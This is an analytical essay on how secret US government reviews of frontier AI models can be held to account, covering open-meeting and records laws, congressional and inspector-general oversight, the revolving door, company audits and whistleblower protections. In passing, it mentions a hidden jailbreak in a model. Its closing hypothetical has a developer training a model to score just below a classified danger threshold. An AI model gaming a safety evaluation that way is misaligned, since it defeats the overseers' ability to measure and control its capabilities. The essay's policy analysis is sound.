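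Governments can also compel access more easily than candour. Officials can tell whether a company has delivered a model, but not whether an engineer is withholding an odd result that worried her. She is more likely to mention it if the penalty is for hiding or ignoring a problem rather than for having one. But the company and the government may disagree about whether a problem was ignored, as Anthropic and the government did in June.

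Developers may also have learned from the episode that they can't count on keeping a jailbreak secret. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable, and a company's partners, investors or competitors could find a jailbreak it tries to hide.

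## Who can hold the participants to account?

Officials cannot count the faults that companies leave out of their reports, and the public knows even less about what officials do with the reports they receive. American law ordinarily checks government through open-meeting rules, records requests, congressional inquiries, internal watchdogs, auditors and lawsuits. Each works less well when the talks are secret, and most apply to agencies, not companies.

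### Open meetings and balanced committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies when officials set up or use a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. The agency must publish a charter, choose members with a fair balance of views, announce meetings and normally let the public attend. It can close a session on classified matters or trade secrets, but it must give its reasons in writing and keep minutes.

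Most talks with AI developers need no special exemption from these duties. CAISI tests each company's models under a separate agreement, and one company giving its own views is not a committee. Officials could also ask Anthropic, Google and OpenAI separately for comments on the August framework. If the three had met regularly to draft joint recommendations, FACA would probably have applied, unless they had met through an exempt body such as ANCHOR-CI.

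The Super Intelligence Force is a harder case. FACA excludes groups made up entirely of federal officials, but Hindustan Times lists two outside participants, David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. In a 2005 case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. Without either, Sacks and Rice could attend every meeting and the Force would still not fall under the act. The act also lets the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, exempt his office's advisory committees for national security reasons, but it is unclear whether the Force, which Trump created, would count as one of them.

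The public may learn more about the report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his council of science and technology advisers, because the council has traditionally operated under FACA.

### Records requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The law does not cover companies, so a journalist can request CAISI's copy of a test report but not the developer's. Four of the law's exemptions are likely to matter for such requests.

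- **Classified information.** Agencies can withhold it if officials classified it properly, and judges rarely overrule them. Sometimes an agency can refuse even to confirm that a record exists.
- **Trade secrets and confidential business information.** In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. It covers commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy.
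- **Information that another law protects.** The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information is one example.
- **Internal advice.** Agencies can withhold drafts and recommendations that officials wrote before making a decision.

Agencies still have to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the protected parts. For a test of an unreleased model, that might be little more than the date and the name of the office.

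Public access also depends on which office keeps the record. FOIA does not cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president, and the public cannot request their papers until five years after he leaves office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Kratsios's office does answer FOIA requests, so the move would not necessarily exempt their records from FOIA.

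But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November, described the new arrangement as informal. An instruction over the telephone may leave no record. Five Democratic senators had raised this problem in a letter of 3 August, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. They asked how officials document the model changes they request, "formally or informally", from a developer, and how this complies with public records laws.

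### Congress, watchdogs and courts

An agency cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress. A committee can demand documents, question officials in a closed hearing and cut an agency's budget. But the majority party controls the subpoenas. House Democrats had to write to the Republican Speaker to request open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

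The minority can also turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally accepts requests from a committee's senior minority member as well as its chair. GAO's auditors can examine secret decisions, as they did with the nuclear-plant rules in 2006. They have more trouble getting access to intelligence agencies, so the NSA's part in the June order would be harder to audit than CAISI's.

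The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate whether anyone pressed CAISI to soften a finding, and the NSA's could examine how that agency sets the cyber threshold. No inspector general covers the White House, so if a decision moved to Cairncross's office, neither would have clear authority over it. Their independence is also limited, since Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

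Courts can compel the government to explain itself, but only if someone has suffered a harm that the law recognises. A hospital that merely distrusts a secret test cannot sue over it. Anthropic could sue over the Pentagon's designation, and the case made public the memorandum in which officials gave their reasons. A company facing export controls is left with mainly constitutional claims, because Congress exempted those decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

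### What three people could learn about one test

Suppose that three weeks before a launch, CAISI finds that a model can break into hospital networks. The developer adds a filter, CAISI tests the model again, and the launch goes ahead on time.

Senators on a committee with jurisdiction have the best chance of getting a full account. They do not need security clearances, although their staff do, and they can ask for a closed briefing on what CAISI found and whether the NSA agreed. They could not repeat the classified parts to their constituents. Senators on other committees might get only a letter with little information.

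A journalist would once have started with CAISI's publications. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. AP reported that CAISI was still not publishing in November. The journalist can file a records request, but she may wait months for a heavily redacted response. She would probably learn more from the developer's safety report, whose contents the company chooses, or from people willing to talk. Both news reports about pressure on CAISI relied on unnamed sources.

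The developer knows the most about its own test, because CAISI gives it the findings. It may not know which tasks are in the classified benchmark, what the NSA told the White House, or whether a competitor with a similar model got an easier review. It also has no published appeals process. The five senators asked the administration to describe one, including advance notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and deadlines for decisions. If the journalist asks an agency for the developer's confidential records, the agency normally has to tell the developer first and let it object.

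### One government in several roles

The US government buys AI models, tests them, promotes them abroad and enforces the law against the companies that make them. It might also become a part-owner of some of those companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives Congress background on that possibility. If the government held shares in a developer, a bad test result could lower the value of those shares.

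Clayton sees no contradiction between promoting a technology and keeping it safe. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said that America had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". But in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission because critics thought it conflicted with safety. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for much the same reason, giving the licensing of power plants to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

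Holding several roles does not prove that officials make biased decisions, and any bias could work for or against the companies. A government that wants American models to sell abroad may judge them leniently, while one that has quarrelled with a supplier may look for faults in its models. AP reported critics' fears that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that working more closely with the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI's budget is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and an office that small has little power to resist whoever can increase its funding.

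### People who change sides

Some of the officials now overseeing AI used to invest in technology. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, was a managing partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Sacks is also a venture capitalist.

Other people have moved from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and she joined Anthropic the following year. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he retired as director of the NSA. The advocacy group Revolving Door Project keeps a list of such moves in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), also from the group,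 argues that these hires help the industry get "lax regulations" and "lucrative contracts".

A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to write a gentler report, even if nobody at the company has mentioned a job. Nothing about Kelly's or Nakasone's move shows that either did a company a favour while in office.

Federal law restricts some of what officials can do when they move to a company. While they are negotiating a job with a company, they may not work on matters that affect it. After they leave, they may never represent that company to the government on a specific contract or case that they handled personally, and senior officials usually have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency on any matter. But former officials can generally advise their new employer in private. For example, a former CAISI tester could not argue with CAISI on her employer's behalf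 about a test she had run, but she could tell her new colleagues what its testers tend to look for.

The best defence of these moves is that few people have trained or attacked a leading model, and most of them learned how at a handful of companies. If CAISI refused to hire them, its testers would understand the models less well than the people they were checking. Removing Collin Burns as director protected CAISI from a possible conflict of interest over his former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but deprived it of someone who knew the subject.

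A new tester can instead agree not to test her former employer's models. This works less well in a field with so few companies. A bad result for OpenAI may also help Anthropic, so a tester who came from either one might have to withdraw from most of the important tests. CAISI could pair testers who came from different companies and publish a list of who has withdrawn from which tests, without revealing any findings.

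### What lawmakers objected to

The most common complaint about the August framework was that nobody outside the talks could read it. The five senators called the government's approach "ad hoc" and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Two months later, Democrats were still pressing for answers, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

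Some Republicans also wanted more openness or oversight. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Senator Todd Young pressed for more oversight, warning of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts, but pointed out that Congress was writing AI law without knowing how the existing reviews worked.

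Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that critics expect too much of the framework, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It argues that the main value of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a better reason to hide the test results than to hide the procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long set public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

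The administration's replies have mostly been general, and the three below don't cover how a company can challenge a decision. Asked about the limits on CAISI, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the administration's AI work as a "whole-of-government effort". An unnamed official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House. Trump told reporters he had to be "careful in both ways", because too many restrictions could let China overtake the United States, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

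The order behind the framework had drawn opposite criticisms in June. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI later that month suggested that both may be right.

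Lawmakers objected to the Super Intelligence Force mainly because it has no basis in statute. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Clayton in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that the country had no coordinated strategy against AI-enabled cyber attacks. They urged the Force to bring in developers of open models, give each agency specific responsibilities and set milestones that outsiders could measure. They also wanted NIST to develop independent ways to judge whether the new defences worked.

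Clayton argues that existing laws on consumer protection and product liability can deal with harm from AI. Those laws are most useful to people who know they have been harmed and by whom. Services Australia waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI about the agent in its Medicare portal.

Several bills would give Congress a firmer role. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Senator Mark Warner that would create a framework for testing models before deployment. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. That would help even minority members, who would no longer have to guess what to ask about.

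### Auditors, board committees and embedded evaluators

Companies have offered some checks of their own, including the outside auditors and board committees promised in the White House Accord. In September 2026 Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. State law can go further by making audits compulsory, as Illinois's SB 315 does. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates how such a law can divide the work. The last row of the table shows the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at nuclear plants.

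| Check | Who appoints the checker | What the checker sees | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord auditor | The company | The company's controls, as far as it gives access | The board committee |
| Accord board committee | The company's board | Reports from staff and the auditor | The board |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by agreement with an outside group | Daily work and unreleased models, within agreed limits | Whoever the agreement names |
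| Audit under SB 1047 | The developer | The material needed to judge whether it followed the law | The public, with redactions; the state attorney general, in full on request |
| NRC resident inspector | The NRC | The plant, every working day | The NRC, which publishes many inspection reports |

In the first three cases, the company chooses who checks it and who sees the result. AP points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, and that the administration has not said how it will monitor the Accord. A compulsory audit solves part of this problem because the company cannot cancel it. But SB 1047 would still have let developers choose their own auditors. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies therefore asked for audits to be both mandatory and independent. They also asked Congress not to replace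 strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

An auditor's access to information matters as much as who hired her. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator has to follow every step to find serious mistakes the agent made along the way. An auditor who reads only a company's policies and a summary of its test scores would therefore miss much of what went wrong in 2026.

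Embedded evaluators should do better on this point. Someone who works in the building may notice that a team skipped a test, while an annual visitor would find out only if told. But an embedded evaluator may also come to like the team or hope for a job there. The NRC has the same worry about its resident inspectors and has traditionally moved them to another plant after at most seven years. The inspectors also work for the NRC, so a plant manager cannot remove them. AI companies could get closer to that arrangement if they paid into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators.

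### Whistleblowers with secrets

Nobody appoints a whistleblower, and she sees whatever her job shows her. The law mainly determines who may read her report.

An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency who learns of a serious abuse involving classified information can report it to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law forbids the agency to punish the whistleblower, for example by revoking their clearance, but giving the classified information to a newspaper would still be a crime. The procedure fits a complaint that the NSA is misusing its cyber threshold. It may not cover a complaint that a developer hid a result from the NSA, because the abuse has to concern an intelligence activity.

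Company secrets have separate rules. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. That is little help to an engineer whose company is about to release a dangerous model legally. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The act gives less protection to employees in other jobs, although they may be the ones who notice the danger.

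An engineer may hold both kinds of secret. Suppose she has a clearance, knows the classified threshold, and believes that her company trained its model to score just below it. She could tell California's attorney general about the training but not the threshold. She could tell the NSA's inspector general about both, but he oversees the agency, not the company. Only a few of her colleagues will know the threshold, so even an anonymous complaint might identify her.
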